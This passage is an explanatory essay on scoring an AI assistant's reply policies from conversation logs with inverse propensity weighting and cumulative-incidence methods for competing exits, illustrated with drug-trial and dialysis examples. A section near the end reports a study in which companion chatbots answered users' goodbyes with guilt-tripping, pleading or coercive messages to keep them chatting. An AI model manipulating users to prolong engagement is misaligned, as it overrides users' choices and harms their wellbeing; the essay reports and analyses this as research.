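# Scoring an AI assistant's reply policy from logs when users leave: inverse-weighted cumulative incidence and competing exits

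## Scoring a reply policy from logs when users leave

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how one decision rule would perform, using records produced by a different rule. A company that runs an AI assistant might use it to estimate whether the assistant would resolve more problems if it asked a clarifying question before answering. The company should probably run a randomized experiment before making a final decision, but experiments take time and traffic, and it already has a large log of past conversations. If the assistant asked first in only some of those conversations, the log contains evidence about both ways of replying.

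Satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a user's problem got solved. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment, and had half of them answer two clarifying questions before seeing the assistant's recommendation. Those people felt better understood and more satisfied, but they also spent less time checking the recommendation and more often accepted it unchanged, including when the researchers had planted a mistake in it.

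Questions may also drive users away. In *ECLAIR*, Murzaku, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a clarifying-question system for an Adobe business assistant and planned to track what percentage of its questions led users to abandon the conversation. Such departures make the log hard to interpret. If a user left after two turns, the record shows no solution, and what an analyst should conclude from that depends on why the record ends.

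### Policies and weights

A policy is a rule, possibly random, that assigns a probability to each available reply in each situation. The context, $x$, describes the situation and includes the user's message, the conversation so far and perhaps the type of account. The reply, $a$, is either a direct answer or a clarifying question in the running example. The outcome, $r$, is 1 if the assistant resolves the problem and 0 if it doesn't. The logging policy, $\pi_0$, is the rule the deployed assistant used to choose the replies in the log. The target policy, $\pi_e$, is the rule the company wants to evaluate. The propensity, $\pi_0(a \mid x)$, is the probability that the logging policy assigned to the reply in the log.

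The analyst also has to decide whether each row of data is a conversation or a user. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) assume each context is a fresh draw that earlier actions don't affect. Conversations fit that assumption if each is a separate errand, but fit it poorly if a user comes back on Tuesday because Monday's answer failed, since Tuesday's context then partly depends on Monday's reply. For an outcome such as "solved within the week", it is safer to make each row a user, with all of that user's conversations in one record. In the examples below, each row is a conversation, and each user has only one.

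The value of the target policy is the average outcome it would produce. Write $\bar r(x,a)$ for the average outcome of reply $a$ in context $x$. The importance weight, $w(x,a)$, is the target policy's probability of giving that reply divided by the logging policy's. Then

$$V(\pi_e) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_a \pi_e(a \mid x)\, \bar r(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_a w(x,a)\, \pi_0(a \mid x)\, \bar r(x,a).$$

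The second step only multiplies and divides by $\pi_0$. But the right-hand side is now an average over contexts and replies as the logging policy produced them, which is exactly what the log contains. With $n$ logged conversations the estimate is then

$$\hat V(\pi_e) = \frac{w(x_1,a_1)\,r_1 + \dots + w(x_n,a_n)\,r_n}{n}.$$

This is inverse propensity scoring. A reply that the deployed assistant gave rarely and the target policy would give often counts for more.

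Suppose a log has 1,000 conversations, half about simple problems and half about complicated ones, and the deployed assistant mostly asked a question before answering when the problem was complicated.

| | Direct answer | Clarifying question first |
|---|---|---|
| Simple problems (500) | 320 of 400 resolved (80%) | 85 of 100 resolved (85%) |
| Tangled problems (500) | 30 of 100 resolved (30%) | 160 of 400 resolved (40%) |
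| All (1,000) | 350 of 500 resolved (70%) | 245 of 500 resolved (49%) |

Asking a clarifying question first does better than answering directly on both simple and hard problems. The raw average in the bottom row wrongly puts direct answers far ahead because most of the clarifying questions went to people with hard problems.

We can now score a target policy that always asks first. Conversations with a direct answer get a weight of 0, because the target policy would never produce them. The propensity of asking was 0.2 on simple problems and 0.8 on tangled ones, so conversations where the assistant asked first get weights of 1/0.2 = 5 and 1/0.8 = 1.25, respectively. The estimated success rate is (85 × 5 + 160 × 1.25) / 1,000, or 62.5%. For a policy that always answers directly, it is (320 × 1.25 + 30 × 5) / 1,000, or 55%. Applying each reply's success rates to an even mix of simple and tangled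 problems gives the same results.

Rankings can reverse in the same way in real data. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes a comparison of two kidney-stone treatments with 350 patients each. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. But doctors had mostly chosen the less invasive procedure for small stones, which are less serious. Surgery had a higher success rate for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Weighting each patient by the inverse of the share of patients with the same stone size who got the same treatment gives success rates of 83.3% for surgery and 77.9% for the less invasive procedure.

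Inverse weighting makes the estimate noisy. With a propensity of 0.01 the weight is 100, so a few conversations can determine the whole estimate. Dudík and colleagues reduce this noise by adding a model of the outcome and using the weights only to correct its errors. The resulting estimate is doubly robust, meaning it stays correct if either the outcome model or the propensities are right.

### Lost records and competing exits

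So far every conversation has had a known outcome. In a real log, resolution takes time, and some records stop before it happens. A conversation is lost to view, or censored, when its record stops while the outcome could still occur. For example, the data extract may end at midnight while the user is still typing, or a user may withdraw consent to logging.

The usual remedy is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which *Inverse probability of treatment-weighted competing risks analysis* writes as

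$$S(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right).$$

Here $d_j$ is the number of problems resolved at time $t_j$, and $n_j$ is the number of conversations still in view and unresolved just before $t_j$. $S(t)$ estimates the probability that a problem remains unresolved at time $t$, so $1 - S(t)$ estimates the share resolved by then. A lost conversation counts in $n_j$ until its record stops. After that, the estimate uses the conversations still in view to represent it.

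A user who gives up and phones a human agent is a different case. If the outcome is resolution by the assistant, it can no longer happen. This is a competing exit. Gran (2024), in *Causal inference with time-to-event outcomes under competing risk*, draws the line neatly: competing events make the outcome impossible, while censoring makes it unobservable. With competing exits about, the quantity to estimate is the cumulative incidence, the probability that the outcome has occurred by a given time when exits can prevent it:

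$$F(t) = \sum_{t_k \le t} S_{\text{all}}(t_{k-1})\, \frac{d_k}{n_k}.$$

$S_{\text{all}}(t_{k-1})$ is the probability of reaching time $t_k$ without a resolution or an exit, and $n_k$ counts only people who have had neither. The formula is the Aalen-Johansen estimator, and each term multiplies the chance of still being there by the chance of a resolution at $t_k$.

In an example with 100 conversations over two days, the assistant resolves 20 problems on the first day, and then 40 users give up. On the second day it resolves 20 of the remaining 40. The cumulative incidence of resolution is 0.20 + 0.40 × 20/40 = 40%, which matches a plain count. If an analyst instead treats the 40 users who gave up as lost records, the Kaplan-Meier estimate is (1 − 20/100) × (1 − 20/40) = 0.40, which implies a resolution rate of 1 − 0.40 = 60%. This includes 20 resolutions that never happened, because the method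 assumes that the users who gave up got help on the second day at the same rate as those who stayed, which was one half.

If a logging fault had instead cut off those 40 records at random, 60% would be the right estimate. The counts are the same in both cases, but the estimates differ by 20 points because the records end for different reasons.

Errors of this size turn up in medicine. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, cite a study of relapse after stem-cell transplants in which the five-year probability was 0.515 when analysts treated death as a lost record and 0.316 when they treated it as a competing event. Lucke, Hazard and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons learned*, use Israeli hospital data from the first wave of COVID-19 and report a 30-day incidence of death of 0.37 when discharge is ignored and 0.24 when it is counted as a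 competing event. Their case is closer to an assistant's log because the people who left the hospital tended to be healthier. A competing exit also doesn't have to be as final as death. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* discusses patients who stop a drug because it doesn't work and so can't later stop it because of side effects.

Whether a departure counts as a competing exit or as loss to follow-up depends on the outcome and on what data the analyst has. In Gran's hospital example, discharge is a competing event when the outcome is death during the stay. If the analyst links the hospital's records to a national death registry and makes death anywhere the outcome, discharge becomes an intermediate stage. Similarly, closing the chat window is a competing exit if the outcome is "resolved in this conversation". If the outcome is "resolved by any means within a week"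 and the company sees only the chat, the user is lost to follow-up and may well have fixed the problem an hour later.

The opposite mistake also happens. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) models time to disengagement for 36 students who donated their chat histories. It counts the end of each history as disengagement, and acknowledges that a student who kept using ChatGPT after donating would appear to have quit.

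Comparing two policies by cumulative incidence gives the total effect, including any effect a policy has by making users leave. The direct effect, which is the effect if no one could leave, is a separate quantity, and estimating it requires stronger assumptions.

### The assumptions

A separate set of weights corrects for lost records. If only half of the conversations of a certain kind are still observed at some point, each remaining one counts double. Using both sets of weights requires the following conditions to hold.

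Consistency means that when the log shows the reply the target policy would have given, the logged outcome is the one that policy would have produced. This can fail when reply labels are too loose. Murzaku and colleagues contrast a generic question, which asks what the user means by "ABC", with one that asks whether the user means the dataset or the segment of that name. A log full of generic questions provides little evidence about a policy that would ask the specific one, even if both are tagged "clarifying question".

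No unmeasured confounding of replies means that, given the recorded context, nothing else affects both the choice of reply and the outcome. This holds by construction if software chose each reply from logged inputs plus a random draw, and the company can then store the exact propensities when the replies are chosen. Otherwise, whether it holds is a matter of judgment. Bottou and colleagues found that users of the Bing search engine clicked the second ad on a page more often when the top ad had a high predicted click rate (7.5% against 6.2%). Splitting the pages by the second ad's own predicted click rate reversed the pattern in both groups. They think the most likely explanation is the user's intention to buy something, which affects both the predictions and the clicks but isn't recorded in the data. They warn that other unknown causes could reverse the conclusion again.

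No unmeasured confounding of losses means that, among conversations with the same recorded history, those that drop out of view would have fared no differently from those that stay. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, point out that a randomized trial doesn't guarantee this, because investigators can randomize treatment but not who drops out. When the assumption fails, the log has informative dropout, and no weight built from recorded facts will remove the bias.

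Positivity requires that every reply the target policy might give had some chance of appearing in the log, and that every kind of conversation had some chance of remaining under observation afterwards. The first condition may fail for clarifying questions. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) found that in two sets of real chat logs, WildChat and Bing Chat, assistants asked for clarification far less often than users had to clarify things themselves. Zheng and colleagues say assistants now ask increasingly often, but this helps only with new logs. If the deployed assistant never asked, the propensity is zero and the importance weight is undefined.

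### Two literatures

Both parts of the method are well established. Weighting by propensity is standard in research on advertising and recommendation, and Dudík and colleagues note that medicine has a very similar problem, in which a patient's characteristics are the context, a treatment is the action, and a "dynamic treatment regime" is a policy. *On Estimation and Cross-validation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Competing Risks* (2021) presents a weighted Aalen-Johansen estimator, which computes cumulative incidence from weighted rates of the outcome and of competing exits. *Nonparametric Efficient Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Competing Risks* (2026) builds on it, with weights for both patients who depart from the regime and patients who drop out of the study.

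In the computing paper *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes under Censoring*, Kubota, Takahashi and Saito (2026) multiply importance weights by weights that account for lost records. They leave out competing exits, and their real data come from a customer reward program.

Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no study that applied the full combination to a deployed assistant, though a company may well have done so in-house or written it up elsewhere. The closest is *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), which uses estimated propensities to score alternative policies from a real coaching assistant's logs and allows for missing user ratings. It works turn by turn, explicitly does not claim to give an unbiased estimate of long-run value, and does not model competing exits.

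Other recent papers address parts of this problem. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) draws Kaplan-Meier curves for how long AI agents go before taking an action that ends the episode, but does not reweight toward a different policy. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) addresses off-policy evaluation for agents by simulating what the target policy would do, which avoids weights. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study usage logs where the same traits that lead users to one model also affect how they judge its output. They get valid comparisons from a small randomized experiment and a simulator, and use the log only to make those comparisons more precise.

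Meta's published method for evaluating a deployed assistant does not use propensities. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on logged conversations to predict whether a user would return within six hours. They ran each candidate assistant on a fixed set of 4,832 cases, scored its replies with the classifier, and converted the differences into predicted changes in engagement. Across 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the predictions reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 81.1%, and none were in the wrong direction. The raw classifier score reached an F1 of 34.3%, with 31 predictions in the wrong direction.

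That is a strong track record for choosing which candidates to test, the use Li and colleagues recommend. But it concerns engagement, and a user who comes back within six hours may be returning because the problem is still there. The training data also leave out every record without a full six-hour window. This does little harm if the windows are short only because of when someone pulled the data, but if they are short for reasons related to how the conversation went, the classifier has learned from a selected group of users.

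## A prostate cancer trial and two ways to treat an exit

Statisticians who work on competing exits often reuse data from an old trial that randomly assigned 502 men with prostate cancer to four arms. Young and colleagues re-analyzed two of the arms, in which 125 men took a high dose of the estrogen diethylstilbestrol (DES) and 127 took a placebo. Prostate cancer killed 26 men in the DES arm and 35 in the placebo arm, while other causes killed 63 and 54. In total, 89 men died in each arm.

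Stensrud, Young and colleagues (2019) note in *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* that DES probably slows the cancer by suppressing testosterone, but also makes the body produce more clotting factors, which raises the risk of cardiovascular death. So the nine missing cancer deaths may have been prevented because the drug held back the cancer, or the drug may have killed some men who would otherwise have died of the cancer. Death from another cause is the competing exit here.

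Young and colleagues estimated both the total effect on cancer deaths, with deaths from other causes left as they happened, and the direct effect, which is the effect if nobody could have died of anything else.

| Risk ratio at five years, estrogen against placebo | Weighted estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer death, total effect | 0.78 | 0.49 to 1.28 |
| Death from other causes, total effect | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.54 |
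| Prostate cancer death, direct effect | 0.98 | 0.56 to 1.59 |

The point estimates suggest that estrogen cut the risk of dying of prostate cancer by 22%, and would have cut it by 2% if no one had died of other causes. All three intervals include 1, so the trial is too small to establish any of these effects. The estimate of the direct effect also depends on the method, and was 0.91 when Young and colleagues modeled the risks of death directly instead of using weights.

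### When an exit counts as censoring

Whether to treat competing exits as censoring is an old dispute. Young and colleagues resolve it by defining censoring according to what the analyst wants to know. An event is a censoring event if it makes the person's future values of the outcome in question unknown, even if that person received the treatment being studied.

If a man in the estrogen arm has a fatal heart attack in the second year, whether his death counts as censoring depends on the question. If we ask whether men on estrogen die of prostate cancer when other causes can also kill them, his death is not censoring, because we know he did not die of prostate cancer and never will. If we ask whether he would have died of prostate cancer had nothing else been able to kill him, his death is censoring, because the heart attack keeps us from observing the answer.

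The 60% resolution rate from the earlier example of 100 conversations may be a correct estimate of what would have happened if nobody could give up, even though it is wrong as an estimate of what did happen.

Under this definition, a patient who stops taking the pills is censored if we are estimating the effect of taking the drug as directed, but not if we are estimating the effect of being assigned to it. The same choice arises when a user switches off a new reply style halfway through a conversation.

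To write the effects down, let $a = 1$ stand for the treatment or the new reply policy and $a = 0$ for the alternative. $Y_t^{a}$ is 1 if the outcome would have occurred by time $t$ under $a$, and $D_t^{a}$ is 1 if the competing exit would have. Adding $\bar d = 0$ to the superscript means that something prevents all competing exits. Assuming nobody is lost to view, the effects are

$$\begin{aligned}
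\text{Total:}\quad & \Pr[Y_t^{1}=1] - \Pr[Y_t^{0}=1] \\
\text{Direct:}\quad & \Pr[Y_t^{1,\bar d=0}=1] - \Pr[Y_t^{0,\bar d=0}=1] \\
\text{Composite:}\quad & \Pr[Y_t^{1}=1 \text{ or } D_t^{1}=1] - \Pr[Y_t^{0}=1 \text{ or } D_t^{0}=1]
\end{aligned}$$

The composite effect is the effect on the outcome and the exit counted as one event, which in the trial is death from any cause. When each event rules out the other, the composite effect is the sum of the total effects on the two events. Young and colleagues' weighted estimates are a 6 percentage point decrease in the risk of cancer death and an 8 point increase in the risk of other death, so the composite effect is an increase of about 2 points in the risk of death.

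### Weights for the direct effect

To estimate the direct effect, the analyst treats deaths from other causes like lost records and gives extra weight to similar men who are still alive. Let $C_j$ be 1 if a man has dropped out of view by month $j$, and $D_j$ be 1 if he has died of another cause by then. A man who is still alive and in view at month $k+1$ gets the weight

$$W_k = \prod_{j=0}^{k} \frac{1}{\Pr[C_{j+1}=0 \mid \text{history}]\;\Pr[D_{j+1}=0 \mid \text{history}]}.$$

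Each man's history consists of his treatment, his recorded traits and the fact that he was alive and under observation a month earlier. Let $h_k$ be the weighted share of the men still at risk who die of prostate cancer in month $k+1$. The risk without competing exits is one minus the product of all the $(1-h_k)$, a weighted Kaplan-Meier estimate.

To estimate the total effect, the analyst drops the second probability from the weight and counts other deaths as competing events, which gives a weighted Aalen-Johansen estimator. No one dropped out of the estrogen trial before month 50, so until then every weight is 1 and the estimate for each arm is the fraction of its patients who have died of prostate cancer.

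In a randomized trial without dropout, randomization is enough to identify the total effect. With a log, we must also assume that there is no unmeasured confounding of replies. Identifying the direct effect requires a much stronger assumption, even in a perfect trial, because deaths from other causes aren't randomized. Among men with the same treatment and history, those who died of other causes must have had the same prospects of dying of prostate cancer as those who lived. If smoking contributes to both kinds of death and the trial didn't record it, the estimate of the direct effect is biased, but the estimate of the total effect isn't. Young and colleagues could adjust only for daily activity, age, hemoglobin and history of cardiovascular disease, all measured at the start, and had no record of later changes. They describe the assumption as particularly strong.

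Positivity is also harder to satisfy. Young and colleagues give the example of infections caught in the hospital, where discharge is a competing exit. Patients who have fully recovered almost always go home, so no similar patients remain on the ward to represent them. An assistant's log has the same gap if everyone who types "forget it" closes the window.

No known intervention stops all deaths from other causes, so no experiment could confirm the estimated direct effect of estrogen. A company has slightly more control over exits, because it could pay people to stay until the end of a conversation. But people paid to stay may behave differently from people kept there by faster replies, so "the effect if nobody left" could differ between the two methods.

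### A treatment that kills early

The total effect also has a serious weakness. Young and colleagues imagine a drug that instantly kills every patient through cardiovascular disease, while patients on placebo die only of prostate cancer. The drug's total effect on prostate cancer death is correctly calculated as protective, because nobody on the drug dies of prostate cancer. Anyone who saw only that number would badly misjudge the drug.

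An assistant can look safe in the same way if it drives users away before they can report harm. Suppose each of two policies has 1,000 users, and the outcome is a report of harmful advice through a form in the chat.

| | Deployed policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Users who leave for good before they could report | 100 | 600 |
| Users who stay | 900 | 400 |
| Reports of harm | 45 | 40 |

Under the new policy, the cumulative incidence of reports falls from 4.5% to 4.0%, a small improvement on that measure. But leaving stops users from reporting harm without preventing the harm. If the outcome were harm itself, the users who left would be lost to follow-up.

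Young and colleagues propose reporting the total effect on the competing exit alongside the total effect on the outcome. For the assistant, reports fall from 4.5% to 4.0% while departures rise from 10% to 60%. The corresponding figures in the estrogen trial are 0.78 and 1.19. Reporting both effects takes little extra work, needs few extra assumptions, and would reveal when a drug kills patients or an assistant drives users away.

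A treatment's effect on cumulative incidence doesn't reveal the mechanism, though. *Estimation of separable direct and indirect effects in continuous time* (2020) describes two scientists who know how a treatment changes the cumulative incidence of both kidney events and death. They still can't agree on how it causes the kidney events, because a treatment that keeps people alive longer also gives their kidneys more time to fail.

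### Comparing only the people who remain

One way to handle exits is to look only at the people who are still there. In the example, 5% of the users who stayed with the deployed policy reported harm, compared with 10% of those who stayed with the new one. These figures are hazards, the rates of the outcome among people who have had neither the outcome nor the exit so far. A reader could take their ratio of 2 to mean that the new policy's advice is twice as harmful.

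But the same counts can arise when the two policies' advice is equally harmful. Suppose 400 of each 1,000 users ask about serious matters and 600 about trivial ones, and that under either policy 10% of the serious users and 1% of the trivial users who stay report harm. The deployed policy loses 100 trivial users, so the remaining 900 users make 45 reports, 40 from serious users and 5 from trivial ones. The new policy loses all 600 trivial users, so the remaining 400 make 40 reports. The hazard doubles from 5% to 10% only because different users left. Weights can't correct this either, since the new policy has no trivial users left to weight.

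Young and colleagues therefore advise against routinely using hazards to measure causal effects. Randomization makes the two groups alike at the start, but a treatment that changes who remains makes them different later, even without competing exits. If a drug saves frail patients in the first year, the treated group has more frail people in the second, and its death rate that year may be higher than the control group's even though the drug harms nobody.

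Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher (2025), in *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data*, defend hazards. They point out that hazards are what analysts can estimate when records stop early, and that a complete hazard function and a survival curve each determine the other. They argue that if a difference between two survival curves in a randomized trial is causal, so is the difference between the two hazard functions, as long as the comparison covers the whole functions rather than a single moment. They also want analysts to routinely convert hazards into probabilities. In the example, that calculation also uses the exit rates and gives 90% × 5% = 4.5% for the deployed policy and 40% × 10% = 4.0% for the new one.

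The two camps disagree less than they seem to. *Revisiting Hazard Ratios* (Edelmann, 2025) shows that the hazard ratio at a given time is a causal effect for the population at the start, in the sense that it contrasts what would happen to that population under each treatment. In general, it is not a causal effect for any group of people who would still be at risk at that time under both treatments. People usually have this second reading in mind when they say a treatment "stops working after a year".

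Gorfine and Nevo (2026) warn in *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models* that if the true hazard ratio changes over time, the single ratio from a standard Cox regression is a weighted average whose weights depend on when records stop. Two companies with identical users and policies could get different ratios because one keeps logs for a week and the other for a month.

### Splitting the treatment in two

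Stensrud and colleagues study the mechanism differently, by imagining the treatment divided into two parts, $a_Y$, which acts on the outcome, and $a_D$, which acts on the competing exit. Real patients get both parts or neither, but we can ask what would happen to a patient who got only one. For estrogen, castration or a drug that blocks the hormone signal for making testosterone comes close to $a_Y$ alone, since both suppress testosterone without estrogen's cardiovascular risk. DES with added testosterone comes close to $a_D$ alone.

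Write $Y_t^{a_Y,a_D}$ for the outcome under a given combination. The total effect then splits into a separable direct effect and a separable indirect effect:

$$\underbrace{\Pr[Y_t^{1,0}=1]-\Pr[Y_t^{0,0}=1]}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Pr[Y_t^{1,1}=1]-\Pr[Y_t^{1,0}=1]}_{\text{indirect}}.$$

Nothing here requires abolishing the exit. In the first difference, people still leave, or die of other causes, as they would without the treatment.

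The difficulty is that the trial contains nobody who got one part without the other. Stensrud and colleagues fill the gap by taking the treated patients and reweighting them so that they escape the competing exit at the placebo group's rate:

$$W_k = \prod_{j=0}^{k} \frac{\Pr[D_{j+1}=0 \mid L,\, A=0,\, \text{still at risk}]}{\Pr[D_{j+1}=0 \mid L,\, A=1,\, \text{still at risk}]}.$$

$L$ stands for the traits recorded at the start and $A$ for the treatment received. In the harm-report example, the weight is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, so the 40 reports under the new policy become 90, or 9% of 1,000 users. If the weighting is valid, the new policy's advice raises reports by 4.5 points (from 4.5% to 9%) and the exits it causes lower them by 5 points (from 9% to 4%), for a net improvement of half a point.

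The weighting is valid only if two conditions hold among people who have had neither event and share recorded traits. The exit part must not change the rate of the outcome, and the outcome part must not change the rate of exit. Stensrud and colleagues call these the dismissible component conditions. An unrecorded common cause of the outcome and the exit, such as smoking in the trial or the seriousness of the question in the chat, violates them. Separable effects therefore share the direct effect's main statistical weakness, but unlike the direct effect, they could be checked by randomizing people to all four combinations of the two parts.

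In the estrogen trial, the method estimates a three-year risk of prostate cancer death of 23% on placebo, 17% on DES and 18% on a hypothetical DES without its effect on other deaths. Of the 6-point reduction, 5 points come from the drug's action on the cancer and 1 point from its effect on other deaths. The 5 points are hard to reconcile with Young and colleagues' direct effect, which was close to zero in the same trial. Their estimate covers five years and removes other deaths, while this one covers three years and keeps other deaths at the placebo level. That could explain the gap if estrogen mostly delays cancer deaths, because the delayed deaths would have time to happen in a longer follow-up where nobody dies of anything else. Chance is at least as good an explanation, since each arm had only about 125 men.

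Some treatments are hard to split into parts with separate effects. Stensrud and colleagues discuss statins, which may reduce both dementia and death by lowering cholesterol. To separate the two effects, they have to imagine a surgically implanted device that carries cholesterol past the small vessels of the brain. A clarifying question seems similarly hard to split, because the extra turn that lets the assistant learn what the user needs also makes some users leave. An assistant's tone and the substance of its advice are easier to separate. A company can write the new advice in the old tone and, unlike a drug company, can have all four combinations of old and new advice and tone running within days.

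Even then, a part of the treatment may not act only through its own path. Stensrud, Hernán and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings*, consider intensive blood pressure treatment, with kidney injury as the outcome and death as the competing exit. One part of the treatment acts on receptors in the kidneys and the other lowers blood pressure generally. But low blood pressure can also injure the kidneys, so the second part can affect the outcome without going through death. The estimate for the kidney part therefore captures only some of the direct effect, and the estimate for the other part mixes direct and indirect effects. Similarly, a curt tone may drive users away and also make those who stay more inclined to complain. *A generalized theory of separable effects in competing event settings*, the published version,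 describes the separable effects in such cases as the effects of modified treatments, which may be all a company needs to know when deciding whether to change the tone.

### Which effect to report

One argument for the total effect is that it doesn't require imagining a world where users can't leave. Gorfine and Nevo note that it compares populations defined at the start, before anyone has left. It is also the effect a company would get by deploying the policy, since users could still leave. And sometimes it matters little how the effect comes about. Young and colleagues suggest that a patient may not much mind if a treatment reduces hospital infections only by getting people discharged sooner, whereas everyone would mind if a drug reduced cancer deaths only by causing heart attacks.

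The direct effect's main attraction is that it excludes this second possibility. If it is protective, that can't be because the treatment kills people in some other way. Gorfine and Nevo doubt that the direct effect is often relevant, because a world without the competing event is frequently impossible. It makes most sense when someone could actually remove the exit. For example, if a chat closes automatically after ten idle minutes, the company can lengthen the limit, so a policy's effect without those closures is a practical question.

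The composite effect needs no hypothetical intervention either, and a randomized trial without dropout identifies it. It may be the most important effect for the men in the estrogen trial, since it concerns whether they live or die, but it doesn't show whether estrogen works against the cancer. It is also awkward for an assistant, because adding departures to reports of harm gives 14.5% against 64%, almost all of it departures, and an outcome such as "got an answer or gave up" would be useless.

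The case for separable effects is strongest when people could build the treatment's separate parts. Gorfine and Nevo see some value in these effects as thought experiments when nobody can build the parts yet, but little when nobody can specify what the parts are. They also list the effect among people who would avoid the competing event under either treatment.

Drug companies routinely face a similar choice. *Interpreting the Estimand Framework From a Causal Inference Perspective* (Zeng, 2026) describes a 2019 international guideline that requires a trial to specify how it handles events that intervene after treatment starts. The guideline's five strategies include a hypothetical strategy, which resembles the direct effect, and a composite strategy.

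### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Some chatbots try to influence the exit itself. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model chat 200 times with each of six popular apps that offer friendship, romance or emotional support, ending each chat with a goodbye. Across five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies to the goodbyes were manipulative, for example because they made the user feel guilty or hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none.

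They then ran a randomized experiment in which 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps. Participants could end the conversation at once with a prominent button or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange with one of these endings and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

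| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages (mean) | Further seconds (mean) | Intention to quit, 0–100 (separate experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

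All five manipulative messages kept people chatting longer. Because De Freitas and colleagues assigned the messages at random and the ten-minute limit applied to everyone, these differences are total effects and can be estimated without weights. A company that scored its replies by engagement would pick the "one more thing" message. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, that message worked about as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15.

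Enjoyment didn't explain the longer chats, however. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative message, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Curiosity explained much of the extra chatting after the "one more thing" message. Across all five manipulative messages, anger helped explain why people sent more replies, but not why they stayed longer.

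A company that scored replies by complaints would have the lethal drug problem in reverse. After the companion grabbed the user's arm, about a third of the people who kept writing objected, with replies such as "Are you threatening me?" The neutral farewell would collect few complaints, partly because it gave people nothing to object to and partly because most of them had already left, and a complaint count can't separate these two reasons.

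Reporting the effect on quitting as well separates the messages more usefully. The arm-grabbing, the plea and the demand for an answer all raised the intention to quit, while "one more thing" and "You're leaving already?" made no clear difference. So the message that prolonged chats most did not clearly raise the intention to quit. This is limited evidence about actual quitting, because the people who rated their intentions had never talked to the companion and were only imagining using the app. Estimating a proper pair of cumulative incidences would require following the same randomized users for weeks and recording who came back and who deleted the app.

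The messages also show how a separable-effects experiment might work. A goodbye reply can contain a hook, which withholds information, and pressure, which makes leaving feel wrong. A company could randomize users to receive neither, either or both. De Freitas and colleagues tested each message separately, so no group received both. But their results suggest that the two parts would not act through separate paths. The arm-grabbing message is almost entirely pressure, and it raised both the intention to quit and the number of messages people sent before they left.

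## Dialysis timing in Ghent and the weighted cumulative-incidence estimator

The estrogen trial assigned each man's treatment once, at random, whereas an assistant chooses a reply at every turn, depending on how the conversation has gone so far. Intensive-care doctors face the same kind of repeated choice when a patient's kidneys start to fail, because each day they can start dialysis or wait. Dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood, can save the patient's life, but it can also cause bleeding, infection or a dangerous drop in blood pressure, and many patients recover without it.

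A team of statisticians and doctors in Ghent, Belgium, used hospital records to estimate how many patients would die if doctors followed a fixed rule, such as starting dialysis once blood pH falls below 7.05. *On Estimation and Cross-validation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Competing Risks*, their methods paper, covers 4,769 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury. The outcome is death in intensive care within 30 days, and leaving the unit alive is the competing exit. The hospital had never adopted any of the rules, and its doctors used their own judgment. That judgment is the logging policy, and each rule is a target policy.

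*Timing of dialysis in acute kidney injury using routinely collected data* (Morzywołek, Steen and colleagues, 2022), the team's clinical paper, covers 5,622 patients. Of those who got dialysis, 43.3% died within 30 days, against 9.9% of those who didn't. A raw comparison would make dialysis look lethal because the patients who got it were much sicker when they arrived.

### Copying patients

The method's three steps are cloning, censoring and weighting. The analyst makes one copy of each patient for every rule under study, then follows each copy as long as the patient's real treatment agrees with that copy's rule. In an invented example, a patient's blood becomes more acidic each day (its pH falls), and doctors start dialysis on the third day.

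| Rule | Day 1: pH 7.25, no dialysis | Day 2: pH 7.15, no dialysis | Day 3: pH 7.05, dialysis starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start below 7.2 | Agrees | Departs, because the rule says start | |
| Start below 7.1 | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| Start below 7.0 | Agrees | Agrees | Departs, because the rule says wait |

The analyst stops following the first copy on day 2 and the third on day 3. This censoring is artificial because the hospital still knows what happened to the patient, but from that day on the record no longer shows what would have happened under the rule. It is the only censoring in the Ghent data, since the team followed every patient until death, discharge or day 30.

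The analyst copies patients instead of sorting them by when they started dialysis because sorting would bias the comparison. A patient who starts on day 6 must have survived until day 6, so a group of late starters contains no early deaths and waiting looks safer than it is. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. With copies, a patient who dies on day 1, before the rules diverge, counts as a death under all of them.

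### Weights that accumulate

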